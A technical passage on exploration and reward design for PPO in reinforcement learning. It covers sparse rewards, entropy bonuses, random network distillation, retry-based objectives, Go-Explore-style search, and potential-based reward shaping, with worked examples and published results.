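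PPO's ranking in this study is less certain than the general pattern. Luo used a single PPO configuration without tuning it for DeepSea. Each batch contained only 58 moves, or about four episodes at depth 14, and PPO made four passes over each batch. The original Atari experiments used batches of 1,024 moves. Larger batches would include more successes per update, so a tuned PPO might well succeed at greater depths.

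### When doing nothing pays better

With a purely sparse reward, an unsuccessful policy keeps trying at random, but small penalties can stop it. Suppose a passage in Cave is full of nettles that give a total penalty of 0.1, and it leads to the exit, which is worth about 0.55 from the start. Entering the passage increases the expected return only if the explorer then finds the exit at least 18% of the time. An untrained explorer almost never does, so its batches contain the penalty but not the exit reward, and PPO correctly lowers the probability of going in. Staying out is then a *local optimum*, because every small change to the policy reduces the return, although a large change would increase it. OpenAI Five's early agents avoided the monster Roshan for the same reason.

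DeepSea contains such a penalty. In the standard rules, each move to the right costs 0.01 divided by the depth, so the full dive costs only 0.01 and the treasure pays a hundred times as much. The returns that Luo reports fit this rule, as the best runs average about 0.99. If a policy steers right with probability *p* in every square, its expected return at depth *N* is

$$J(p) = p^N - 0.01\,p$$

The slope of this function shows which way the exact gradient pushes the policy:

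$$J'(p) = N p^{N-1} - 0.01$$

For a random diver, with *p* = 0.5, the slope is +0.053 at depth 8, +0.010 at depth 10, −0.004 at depth 12 and −0.010 at depth 16. So from a depth of about 12, the gradient points away from the treasure even if the program averages over every possible episode. At depth 16, it points towards the treasure only if the diver steers right more than 61% of the time. Luo's methods also began to fail at around this depth.

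This effect is visible in the failed runs. A random diver loses 0.005 per episode to movement penalties. At depth 16, the typical loss was 0.0049 for A2C, 0.0024 for PPO and 0.00005 for Disco103. By the rule above, A2C was still steering right about 49% of the time, PPO about 24% and Disco103 less than 1%. If PPO steered right 24% of the time in every square, avoiding these small penalties would have made its chance of reaching the treasure tens of thousands of times lower than a random diver's.

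The entropy bonus should have prevented this. A2C and PPO both used a coefficient of 0.01, which is large compared with a penalty of 0.0006 per move. A policy that balances the two steers right 48% of the time, which is very close to A2C's behaviour. PPO responded more strongly to the penalty, plausibly because advantage normalisation can make the bonus weak relative to even a tiny penalty.

#### The Atari scores of 2017

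The original PPO paper also reports scores for several games in which rewards are hard to find. Each score is an average over the last 100 episodes of three runs, each with 10 million moves.

| Game | A2C | ACER | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.0 | 0.3 | 42.0 |
| Venture | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Pitfall | −55.0 | −16.9 | −32.9 |
| Freeway | 0.0 | 0.0 | 32.5 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to cross a room with deadly drops and a rolling skull to reach the first reward, a key worth 100 points. PPO averaged 42 points, so it got the key in fewer than half of its episodes. In Venture, none of the three algorithms scored. One would expect both results if most batches contained no reward.

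Pitfall adds penalties for hitting logs or falling into holes, while treasure deeper in the jungle is worth thousands of points. A player who avoids every hazard but finds no treasure scores 0, which beats all three algorithms. Standard Atari code makes this worse by clipping rewards, so that a treasure counts no more than a single collision. The scores show that the agents did not collect treasure regularly, but they can't show whether PPO had learned to avoid moving or was still hitting logs.

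PPO learned Freeway despite its sparse reward, while the other two algorithms did not. The player guides a chicken across a busy road and gets a point for each crossing, which random play rarely achieves. Crossing mostly requires pressing "up" repeatedly, so a policy that happens to favour that action may find the reward.

PPO had no special method for exploration in these runs, so the scores say little about what later versions with exploration bonuses can do.

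#### Avoiding battle in TABX

Agents can also learn to avoid a fight. *TABX* (Lee, Oh and Lee, 2026) presents a battle simulator in which a team gains reward for damaging the enemy and loses it for taking damage. A win adds 1 at the end and a loss subtracts 1. Lee and colleagues observe that the penalty for losing often makes agents avoid combat altogether, so the simulator counts a battle as lost if time runs out with both teams equally healthy.

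Discounting weakens this countermeasure. Suppose a battle can last 300 steps, and a clumsy attack gets the whole team killed after 50. The team is penalised 1 for the lost health and 1 for the defeat, a total of about 1.2 after discounting with γ = 0.99. If the team stays away instead, it receives a penalty of 1 at step 300, which discounts to about 0.05. Until the team can attack well, hiding therefore has a much higher discounted return.

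This problem is especially severe in two of the simulator's tasks, "pingpong" and "encirclement", where an enemy shoots from a fixed position. The agents lose health as soon as they come within range, and they earn no positive reward until they move close, turn to face the enemy and land a hit. There are few ways to approach in pingpong, while in encirclement the agents can also come from the enemy's blind side.

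### What the entropy bonus can and cannot do

The entropy bonus can keep options open. In a state with two actions, the policy that best balances reward and bonus gives the worse action a probability of

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\Delta/c_2}}$$

where Δ is the difference in value between the actions and c₂ is the entropy coefficient. With c₂ = 0.01 and a difference of 0.05, the worse action keeps a probability of 0.7%. The policy will therefore continue to try it occasionally, and can change course if it turns out to be better than the critic thought. But with a difference of 0.1, the probability falls to 0.005%, so the protection disappears quickly when the known reward is larger. Raising the coefficient restores it, at the price of more random moves everywhere.

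The entropy bonus rewards the policy for choosing actions more randomly in the states it visits, but not for reaching parts of the game the agent has never seen, so it cannot guide the agent through a long detour. In DeepSea, the most it can do by itself is restore uniformly random play, which leaves the odds of a first success at one in thousands or millions.

Too much randomness can even stop an agent from exploring far from its starting point. In a straight corridor with the exit 60 squares away and 200 moves to reach it, an agent that moves forwards or backwards with equal probability gets there about once in 25,000 episodes, because most of its moves cancel out. An agent that moves forwards 70% of the time gets there in more than nine episodes out of ten. If no reward has appeared yet, the entropy bonus pushes this second agent back towards choosing both directions equally often. The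 bonus may have done little harm in Freeway only because PPO found the reward early enough.

Luo tested an entropy term in Disco103, and it seems to have helped agents find the treasure but made them worse at keeping it. At depth 14, seven of 15 runs had a positive return with the term, compared with four without it. At depth 8, all the runs found the treasure, but only nine solved the game with the term, compared with all 15 without it. The greatest depth that most runs solved fell from 12 to 10 when the term was added. Luo chose the coefficient on a different game and also lowered the learning rate, so the entropy term may not explain the whole difference.

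Lee and colleagues used multi-agent PPO on two shooting tasks, comparing entropy coefficients of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05 with five seeds per setting. They also tested PPO with an exploration bonus, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. In encirclement, the middle coefficient did about as well as the bonus after roughly 20 million steps, though the bonus brought faster progress at first and its results varied widely between seeds. In pingpong, where the approach is narrower, PPO with the bonus began to win regularly after about 15 million steps and later learned an effective way of fighting. Lee and colleagues describe their experiments as mainly illustrative, but the difference between the tasks makes sense, because random variation can be enough when many routes lead to the reward and is much less likely to work when the agents have to accept losses along one particular route.

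## Exploration bonuses, demonstrations and curricula

An exploration bonus like the one Lee and colleagues tested lets PPO compute useful advantage estimates before the agent has earned any reward in the game.

The simplest exploration bonus depends on visit counts. In Cave, the program could give a bonus of 1/√n for the n-th visit to a square, which is 1 the first time and 0.1 the hundredth. An explorer who steps into a new passage immediately gets a positive advantage, and PPO makes that step more likely. As the passage becomes familiar, its bonus shrinks below that of the unexplored squares beyond it. Counting works poorly in most video games because almost every screen differs from all earlier ones by at least a few pixels.

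### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, replaced the count with a neural network's prediction error. Their method, RND, adds four steps to PPO:

1. Before training, create a *target network* with random weights and never change them. It turns an observation x into a list of numbers f(x) that have no particular meaning.
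2. Create a *predictor network* f̂ and train it on the agent's observations to reproduce the target's output.
3. For each observation, pay a bonus equal to the predictor's squared error:

$$i_t = \left\lVert \hat{f}(x_t) - f(x_t) \right\rVert^2$$

4. Divide the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the bonus returns, so that its scale stays steady, and add it to the game's reward.

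The method works because networks make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data. Burda and colleagues checked this by training a predictor on images of handwritten digits, using many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. The predictor's error on new images of that other digit fell as the number of training examples of it increased.

The critic has two outputs, one for the return from the game and one for the return from the bonus. Their sum is the total value, V = V_E + V_I. Separate outputs allow a different discount for each return. In the main comparison, γ was 0.999 for the game's reward and 0.99 for the bonus, which gives effective horizons of 1,000 and 100 moves.

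The two returns also differ at the end of a game. The game's return stops there, but the bonus return continues into the next game. Suppose a risky jump in Cave leads to a hidden chamber. If death ended the bonus return, the agent would lose the bonuses for all the discoveries it could still have made after a failed jump, and PPO would train it to avoid the jump. With a continuing return, it loses only the time needed to walk back. The game's return has to stop because otherwise the agent could collect a reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat.

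#### Results in 2018

Burda and colleagues compared PPO with RND, plain PPO, and PPO with a *dynamics bonus*, which pays for errors in predicting the next observation.

| Game | Plain PPO | PPO with RND | PPO with dynamics bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,712 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 33 | 69,571 |
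| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall | 0 | −3 | 0 | 6,464 |

RND made a large difference in three games and little or none in the others. Its score on Montezuma's Revenge was a record for methods that used no demonstrations and had no access to the game's internal state.

Some of the progress on Montezuma's Revenge came from scale alone. Plain PPO also improved, from 42 points in 2017 to a far higher score in 2018, when most runs lasted about 490 million steps instead of 10 million, with batches of 16,384 steps instead of 1,024. A random player gets the first key about once in half a million steps, so a batch 16 times as large is about 16 times as likely to contain it.

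Without any game reward, the RND agent still found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one run found 21. Letting the bonus return continue after death increased the number of rooms found, but hardly changed the average score once the game's reward was included. Raising the discount factor for the game's reward from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the score, but raising the bonus's discount factor as well made the score worse. Two critic outputs did no better than one when both returns stopped at death, so the benefit of having two is that each return can have its own settings.

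These comparisons are noisy. When Burda and colleagues reran their best setting with ten new seeds, the results differed a lot from the original five. They suspect that a few early choices, such as going left or right out of the first room, decide much of a run's score. (They had also changed their code in the meantime.)

### How bonuses go wrong

An exploration bonus can help PPO find a reward, but PPO then maximises the sum of the reward and the bonus, which may not match what the designer wants.

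The best-known example is the *noisy-television problem*. An agent that earns a bonus for failing to predict the next observation can keep earning it forever by watching a television that shows static. Burda and colleagues saw this happen in Montezuma's Revenge. They tested with *sticky actions*, meaning that the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so an agent at the border between two rooms could not reliably predict which room it would be in next. The agent with the dynamics bonus moved back and forth between two rooms and scored lower than plain PPO.

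RND avoids this problem because the target's output depends only on the current observation, so the predictor can learn it without having to predict future observations. But if the static never repeats, the predictor keeps receiving new images, and its error may stay high for a long time.

Bonuses can also draw the agent towards danger. Once the RND agent had collected the rewards it could reliably get, it often jumped back and forth over a rolling skull or moved in between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such situations stay novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the training data.

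An exploration bonus that is too large can outweigh the game's own reward. Suppose a bat-filled chamber next to the exit of Cave gives a bonus of 0.02 per move, and familiar squares give none. With γ = 0.99, staying in the chamber is worth 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2, while the exit is worth 1. PPO will keep the explorer in the chamber until the bonus falls below about 0.01 per move. With RND the bonus should eventually fall that far, but a noisy television could keep it high for the whole of training.

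A bonus can also fade too soon. Suppose the exit lies at the far end of Cave's west wing. The explorer learns its way through half of that wing, and the bonus there runs out. In the next few batches the explorer happens to go east, where everything is new, and PPO makes the policy more likely to go east. Once the east wing is familiar too, the unexplored half of the west wing would still give a bonus, but the explorer would first have to cross 30 squares that give no reward. PPO has discarded the old data, and the policy no longer goes west. When Burda and colleagues ran more copies of the game, they trained the predictor on only part of each larger batch so that the bonus didn't fade faster and the policy had time to learn from it.

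Even a lasting bonus may be too weak to support a long plan. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors, and each key can be used only once. To finish the level, the player has to save two keys for the last two doors and give up the immediate reward of opening easier ones. The RND agent did this only rarely, by accident.

### RePPO: exploration through retries

In *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying*, Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026) changed the objective instead of adding an exploration bonus. They scored a policy by the best result of several attempts rather than the average result of a single attempt.

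Suppose one of two chests holds a treasure worth 1, and it is the east chest with probability 0.75. A policy opens the east chest with probability p. With one attempt, it should always choose east. With two attempts, the expected best result is

$$0.75\left[1-(1-p)^2\right] + 0.25\left[1-p^2\right] = 0.25 + 1.5p - p^2$$

This is largest at p = 0.75, so the best policy now opens the west chest a quarter of the time. Trying the same chest twice would gain nothing.

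A game rarely lets the agent retry a move from the same position, so their algorithm, RePPO, uses a critic that estimates Q(s,a) for every action. For a recorded move with return R, it calculates how much R is expected to exceed the best of m − 1 other actions drawn from the policy:

$$\text{EI}_m = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\; R - \max_{j \le m-1} Q(s,a_j)\right)\right]$$

RePPO subtracts the average of this quantity over the policy's actions and uses the result as the advantage in the clipped objective. An exact formula extends the calculation to non-integer m. At m = 1, RePPO is essentially PPO with a Q-critic.

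A larger m keeps the policy random for longer, even if the values are certain. If one action is worth 1 and the other 0, the objective is 1 − (1 − p)^m, where p is the probability of the better action. At p = 0.9 its slope is 1 for m = 1 and 0.56 for m = 1.4, so PPO's updates push the policy less strongly towards always choosing the better action.

On four MinAtar games, RePPO with m between 1.2 and 1.4 scored higher overall than PPO with an entropy bonus or RND. Some of the difference may come from λ, which was 0.8 for RePPO and 0.95 for PPO, but RePPO did worse at m = 1, so the retries probably contributed. On Craftax, a large survival and exploration game, RePPO earned 11.87% of the maximum reward, about the same as PPO with an entropy bonus (11.66%) and more than PPO without one (9.31%). Adding RND to PPO with the entropy bonus barely changed the score (11.68%).

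Nishimori and colleagues also tested RePPO on ten Atari games that an earlier study had classed as hard to explore but rich in rewards, including Ms. Pacman, Q*bert and Frostbite. They ran five seeds per setting for 10 million steps each. RePPO did best with m between 0.9 and 1.0, meaning little or no extra exploration, and PPO did better without an entropy bonus than with one. Nishimori and colleagues conclude that these games may need relatively little exploration.

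The ten games don't include Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall or Venture, so the results don't directly show how RePPO performs with sparse rewards. Its formula gives little reason to expect it to help there, because if every return and every estimate is zero, the advantage is also zero, as in ordinary PPO. Nishimori and colleagues describe the behaviour they saw as closer to random variation in actions than to a planned search for information.

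### Training backwards from a demonstration

If the agent can't get from the start to the reward, the program can start it close to the reward instead. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, did this with one recorded game:

1. Restore the game to a moment near the end of the recording.
2. Let PPO play on from there and learn from the game's ordinary reward.
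3. When at least 20% of attempts match or beat the recording's score from that point on, move the starting point slightly earlier.
4. Repeat until the agent starts at the beginning of the game.

In the version of Cave with 20 junctions, random play gets through the last junction half the time and through the last two a quarter of the time, so the starting point soon moves back to the third from last. Random play succeeds 12.5% of the time from there, so a batch of 50 episodes contains about six successes, which is plenty for PPO to learn from. Starting from the entrance, it would need about a million episodes to see one. Each later stage adds one unfamiliar junction to a route the policy has mostly learned. Salimans and Chen confirmed the effect on a similar toy problem, where training time grew with the square of the route's length instead of exponentially.

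The agent only has to match the score of the recorded game, not imitate its moves, so it can find a better way to play. Salimans and Chen, who were novices at Montezuma's Revenge, recorded a game of 71,500 points with a tool that let them rewind after mistakes. The agent reached 74,500 by picking up extra diamonds, and it used a reappearing key they hadn't known about. Training took two weeks on 128 GPUs and about 50 billion frames (most Atari experiments use about four frames per move), and they had enough compute for only one run.

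The agent had learned a fairly narrow route. With sticky actions its average score fell to 10,000, and with 1% random actions to 8,400. The entropy bonus also needed careful tuning, because a policy that was too random made too many mistakes to match the demonstration's score over a long game, and one that was too certain stopped trying alternatives. Salimans and Chen found no settings that worked for the whole of Gravitar or Pitfall. They suspect that the images in those games are harder to interpret, since larger networks helped somewhat.

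### Go-Explore: returning before exploring

Backward training needs someone to supply a successful game. Go-Explore, which Ecoffet and colleagues introduced in 2019, lets the program find one by itself. It groups similar screens into cells and keeps an archive with a saved game state for each cell it has reached. It then repeatedly loads a saved state, explores from there and adds any new cells to the archive. In Cave, the halfway point of the west wing would stay in the archive, so the program could return to it no matter how long it had spent in the east.

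This search does not use PPO. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) describe training a policy afterwards, using the best games found as demonstrations for Salimans and Chen's backward method. This second phase is necessary because a stored sequence of moves can fail if the game contains any randomness.

Without game-specific knowledge, Go-Explore scored 43,791 on Montezuma's Revenge, more than five times RND's score. But it explored a version of the game without randomness, and the designer had to decide which screens belong in the same cell. *Optimistic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) argued that the method isn't easy to extend to other tasks.

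### Uncertainty-guided tree search

Like Go-Explore, Mhammedi and Cohan's method, GowU, separates search from learning, but it uses RND's prediction error in place of cells. The error only helps to decide which game states to continue from and isn't used as a reward.

On Atari, GowU runs four groups of 32 game copies. Each copy picks a random action and mostly repeats it for 5 to 20 moves. Copies that lose a life jump to the state of the group's "winner", the surviving copy with the highest score. Ties go to the copy with the largest RND error. When a whole group dies, its copies go back to earlier states and try again. After every 6 to 20 rounds, depending on the game, all the copies in a group move to the winner's state. Groups that have fallen behind in score jump to the best state found by any group.

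The search produces a successful game but no policy. PPO then trains backwards on ten such games. Each game comes from a separate search and is divided into up to ten segments.

| Method | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall | Venture |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with RND | 8,152 | −3 | 1,859 |
| BYOL-Hindsight, a newer curiosity method | about 14,500 | about 16,200 | about 2,300 |
| Go-Explore without game-specific knowledge | 43,791 | 6,945 | 2,281 |
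| GowU, games found by the search | 98,249 | 54,440 | 5,012 |
| GowU, policy after PPO training | 196,312 | 101,972 | 6,436 |

Mhammedi and Cohan claim that the results in the last row are the best so far without game-specific knowledge. All their tests used sticky actions. The search failed on Montezuma's Revenge when it did not use the RND error to choose between tied copies, so it needed an estimate of novelty even though no agent was trained to maximise that estimate.

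Random exploration from restored states found the rewards, and PPO then used the recordings to train a policy that works from the start of a game despite sticky actions. The trained policies also scored roughly twice as high as the recordings on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, perhaps because each policy could combine lessons from ten different recorded games. Salimans and Chen's version of backward training had failed on Pitfall. The new version used a different network, different segments and a different number of demonstrations, so it isn't clear which change led to the improvement.

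The tenfold gain in exploration efficiency that Mhammedi and Cohan report applies only to the search. Producing one Montezuma policy took about 4 billion frames for ten searches and another 15 to 20 billion for PPO, while most of the RND runs used 2 billion. Even with 16 billion frames, RND averaged only 10,070, so extra data alone doesn't explain the gap in scores.

The method also used some knowledge of the games. The search treated a lost life as a dead end, and in Pitfall it treated any loss of points the same way. It ran Pitfall without the usual 20-minute limit and blocked a bug in Montezuma's Revenge. Expert humans have scored more than ten times the 71,500 points in Salimans and Chen's recording, so an average of 196,312 is far above an ordinary player's score but well below the best human scores.

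### What each method needs

| Method | Restoring mid-game states | Demonstration | Measure of novelty | Known successful ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND | No | No | Yes | No |
| RePPO | No | No | No | No |
| Backward training | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, from the demonstration |
| Go-Explore | Yes | No, finds its own | Yes, through its cells | No |
| GowU | Yes | No, finds its own | Yes, RND error | No |

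The strongest results on these games all depend on restoring saved states. Most simulators can do this, and the finished policy doesn't need it. A game that runs on someone else's server usually can't, so the remaining options are RND and, if ordinary play already finds some reward, RePPO.

If the designer knows what a nearly finished game looks like, a simpler option is to start training from such positions. The Generals.io agent of 2026 began with the two bases a few steps apart, which required control over the starting positions but no recorded game or novelty measure. This is harder to do in Montezuma's Revenge, where a useful starting position must also include the right keys and open doors. A recorded game supplies these automatically.

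## Reward shaping and when it is safe

A designer who cannot restore saved positions can still reward the agent for making progress. These rewards give PPO something to learn from in almost every batch, but a small mistake in defining them can change which policy is best.

### A bonus that pays for pacing

Suppose the designer of Cave adds a reward of 0.1 for every move that brings the explorer closer to the exit and subtracts nothing for moves away from it. After 59 moves along the shortest route, the explorer stands beside the exit. Leaving now earns 1.1 (1 for the exit and 0.1 for the last step). Stepping back and forth earns 0.1 on every second move, or about 3.8 over the next 140 moves after discounting. The best policy is therefore to walk to the exit and pace in front of it until time is almost up.

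A classic example of faulty reward shaping comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), which used SARSA, a value-based method, to teach an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first, the researchers rewarded riding towards the goal but did not penalise riding away from it. According to their account, quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest. The fault was in the reward, so replacing SARSA with PPO would not have fixed it.

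### Potential-based shaping

The remedy is to take the bonus back when the agent moves away. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the form this has to take. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ(s), which can be any function that gives each state a number, and adds the following reward to a move from s to s′:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

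Their theorem states that every policy that is optimal with this extra reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa.

To prove it, add up the discounted shaping rewards over an episode of T moves:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left(\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \gamma^t\Phi(s_t)\right) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. In a game that never ends, γ^TΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potential stays within fixed limits. The shaped return is therefore

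$$R' = R - \Phi(s_0)$$

The policy does not affect the starting state, so shaping lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount and cannot change how policies rank. Likewise, from any later state s, both V(s) and Q(s,a) fall by Φ(s), so their difference, the true advantage, stays the same. This holds for bad policies as well as optimal ones, so, as Klassen notes, a nearly optimal policy for the shaped game is also nearly optimal for the original.

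In Cave, let the potential be −0.1 times the number of moves to the exit, so it is zero at the exit. The table compares the explorer's two options on the square beside the exit.

| | One-sided bonus | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Leave at once | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Pace for 140 moves | 3.8 | 0.08 |

With the potential, the shaping reward is −0.098 for stepping back and 0.101 for returning. These would cancel without discounting, but with it each round trip adds about 0.002. An explorer who paced back and forth forever would collect only 0.1 in total, while leaving gives the same 0.1 immediately, plus 1 for the exit.

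Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the game, any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or multiplying all rewards by a positive number may alter the best policy. Some of these changes are still harmless in a particular game. In Cave, for example, a penalty of 0.001 per move is not potential-based, but the shortest route to the exit remains the best policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by characterising all the changes that preserve the optimal policies.

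The guarantee also holds in self-play. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria of a game with several players unchanged. Because the shaping terms telescope, each player's return shifts by a constant whatever the others do, so no player gains a new reason to change strategy.

### Conditions that are easy to break

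The potential has to be zero wherever the game really ends. Suppose a strategy game gives a reward of 1 for a win, uses γ = 1, and has a potential between −1 and 1 that measures the agent's lead in territory. If the program doesn't set the final position's potential to zero, a win with a lead of 0.2 is worth 1.2 and a win with a lead of 0.9 is worth 1.9. An agent that could capture the enemy's base then gets more reward by conquering the rest of the map first. With a final potential of zero, the shaping reward on the last move cancels the lead bonus, and both wins are worth the same.

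When a time-out only interrupts the game and the program bootstraps from the critic, the last state should keep its ordinary potential. Setting it to zero would penalise the agent for the progress it had made before the time-out.

The discount in the shaping reward also has to match the one PPO uses. Suppose a programmer leaves it out and sets the shaping reward to Φ(s′) − Φ(s), while PPO trains with γ = 0.99. An explorer who enters a chamber with a potential 1 higher than its surroundings receives a reward of 1. Leaving 50 moves later gives a reward of −1, which discounting shrinks to −0.61. The round trip therefore adds 0.39 to the return, and the explorer can repeat it.

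Reward clipping can bring the circling back even if the shaping is correct. Suppose an explorer climbs a ledge in three moves, each raising the potential by 1, and then jumps down, which lowers it by 3. Ignoring the small effect of discounting, the shaping rewards for this loop add up to zero. Atari code that keeps only the sign of each reward turns them into three rewards of +1 and one of −1, a total of +2 per loop. Anyone using potential-based shaping should therefore check that clipping does not change any of the rewards.

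### What shaping does inside GAE

PPO doesn't use the return directly. It computes advantages from one-step errors, and with shaped rewards and a critic V′ these are

$$\delta'_t = r_t + \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) + \gamma V'(s_{t+1}) - V'(s_t)$$

Collecting the terms for each state gives

$$\delta'_t = r_t + \gamma\left[V'(s_{t+1}) + \Phi(s_{t+1})\right] - \left[V'(s_t) + \Phi(s_t)\right]$$

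This is the one-step error for the original reward and a critic V′ + Φ. Generalised advantage estimation only adds up these errors with fixed weights, so the two set-ups produce identical advantages for every λ and every segment length. (At a real ending the program sets V′ to zero, which is why Φ has to be zero there too.)

The critic's training is also the same in both cases. Its target is the old estimate plus the advantage, so adding Φ to both the estimate and the target leaves the error unchanged. With potential-based shaping, the designer therefore gives the critic a first guess, Φ, and the network learns the correction. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves a similar result for methods that learn action values. An agent whose initial Q-values come from the potential makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping rewards.

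The strength of the hint depends on λ. If the critic still outputs zero and the game has given no reward, the advantage over a long segment is

$$\hat{A}_t = \gamma(1-\lambda)\sum_{l=0}^{\infty}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\Phi(s_{t+l+1}) \;-\; \Phi(s_t)$$

At λ = 0, the shaping term compares the potential after the next move with the current one, so PPO favours moves that raise it immediately. At λ = 0.95, it compares the current potential with a weighted sum of later ones, mostly from the next 17 moves or so. At λ = 1 over a complete episode, the sum disappears and only −Φ(s_t) remains. This is the same for every action in the state, so it acts as a baseline, which can make the gradient more or less noisy but doesn't change its expected value. If a segment stops mid-episode, though, the potential of its last state still enters through bootstrapping, so PPO gets some guidance even at λ = 1.

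The hint is also temporary. As long as the explorer never reaches the exit, training moves V′ + Φ towards zero, just as it shrinks the estimates of any critic trained without reward. The network's output approaches −Φ, which cancels the designer's guess. If the explorer hasn't found the exit by then, PPO has nothing left to learn from. This is unavoidable because, by the theorem, shaping leaves the true advantages unchanged and so cannot enlarge a true policy gradient that is almost zero. Shaping helps only while the critic's errors still steer the explorer towards the exit.

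### Choosing a potential

The ideal potential is the value function. If the policy is optimal and Φ equals its true values, the correct V′ is zero everywhere, so the critic has nothing left to learn. Schulman and colleagues show that when the critic is used as the potential, GAE is a sum of shaped rewards with the steeper discount γλ.

A designer who doesn't know the value function can estimate it. Klassen describes how Ng and colleagues did this in a grid world where every move costs 1 and goes in the intended direction 80% of the time. They divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 and used the negative of the result, which is roughly the cost still to come. In another version, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was

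$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t$$

where n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the moves needed to reach the goal directly. With t = 100, the potential starts at −90 and rises by 20 with each flag. The same approach could work for the keys and doors of an adventure game, if the program can read which ones the player has already dealt with.

A poor potential does not change the best policy but can make it much harder to find. Suppose Cave's potential uses the straight-line distance to the exit, and the nearest square by that measure is a dead end behind a wall. The real route first leads 20 squares away from the exit, and each of those steps lowers the potential. PPO therefore learns to stay in the dead end, exactly as it would if its critic overvalued that part of the cave.

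The scale of a potential-based reward is easier to choose, because doubling the potential cannot change the best policy, whereas doubling an ordinary bonus can. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares the two kinds on a humanoid robot and finds that potential-based terms sped up learning only marginally, but that learning was much less sensitive to their scale. Among game-playing agents, the Generals.io agent of 2025 used a potential for land, army and castles, while OpenAI Five used dense rewards that were not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

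### Fading out a dense reward

Another way to protect the final objective is to remove the extra reward during training. Bansal and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, did this with the simulated robots that Gleave and colleagues later attacked. The robots, some humanoid and some four-legged, learned contests such as sumo by self-play with PPO. A humanoid that cannot stand up has little chance of winning by skill, so Bansal and colleagues began with a dense reward for basic abilities such as standing and walking. They called this an exploration curriculum. The reward at each step was

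$$r_t = \alpha\,s_t + (1-\alpha)\,R_t$$

where s_t is the dense reward and R_t is the result of the contest, which is zero until the last step. The weight α fell steadily to zero early in training, and for the rest of it only the result counted.

The agents became highly dexterous and learned skills such as tackling, ducking and fooling their opponents. Bansal and colleagues point out that it could be difficult to write a reward for many of these skills. A reward for standing and walking doesn't describe them, so the agents must have learned much of their behaviour from competing.

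Unlike a potential, a dense reward of this kind doesn't have to satisfy any condition, because it has no effect on the final objective. It also keeps its influence for as long as α is above zero, whereas the critic gradually absorbs a potential. But the agent must be able to earn the real reward by the time the dense one disappears. In the version of Cave with regrowing mushrooms, circling the patch is worth 1.7α under this formula and walking straight to the exit is worth 0.55(1 − α), so the exit becomes the better choice once α drops below 0.24. But an agent that has only circled may never have seen the exit, and PPO cannot reinforce a route that doesn't appear in its data. This is less of a problem in contests such as sumo, where even unskilled wrestlers fall over and produce a winner.

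Fading suits PPO in one respect, because PPO discards each batch after use and so never trains on rewards calculated with an old value of α. A method that stores past play would have to recalculate its stored rewards. PPO's critic still has to adjust as the reward changes, which is a reason to lower α gradually.

### Removing the income from loitering

In *PPO vs. SAC*, Fallahiarezoodar and Zhu (2026) used a robotics task to test whether a potential-based reward fixes the problems that a badly shaped one causes for PPO. They trained a simulated spacecraft with two robot arms. Each arm had to bring its gripper to a target and turn it to the right angle, and an episode succeeded only if both arms were in position at the same time. The experiment compared PPO with *soft actor-critic* (SAC), which stores past moves and keeps learning from them.

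Each arm received a reward on every step for being close to its target, and a success earned 300 and ended the episode. An earlier design also gave the arms a bonus on every step for each completed part of the task, and the policy learned to stay just short of success so that it could keep collecting the bonus. The one-time reward of 300 was meant to prevent this.

| Five seeds, 4 million steps each | PPO | SAC |
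|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 7.4% | 78.6% |
| Median episode length | 569 steps | 123 steps |
| Median total reward | 1,424 | 347 |

PPO earned four times as much reward as SAC but failed at the task. The arms it controlled hovered a few centimetres from the targets, and it collected the reward for being close.

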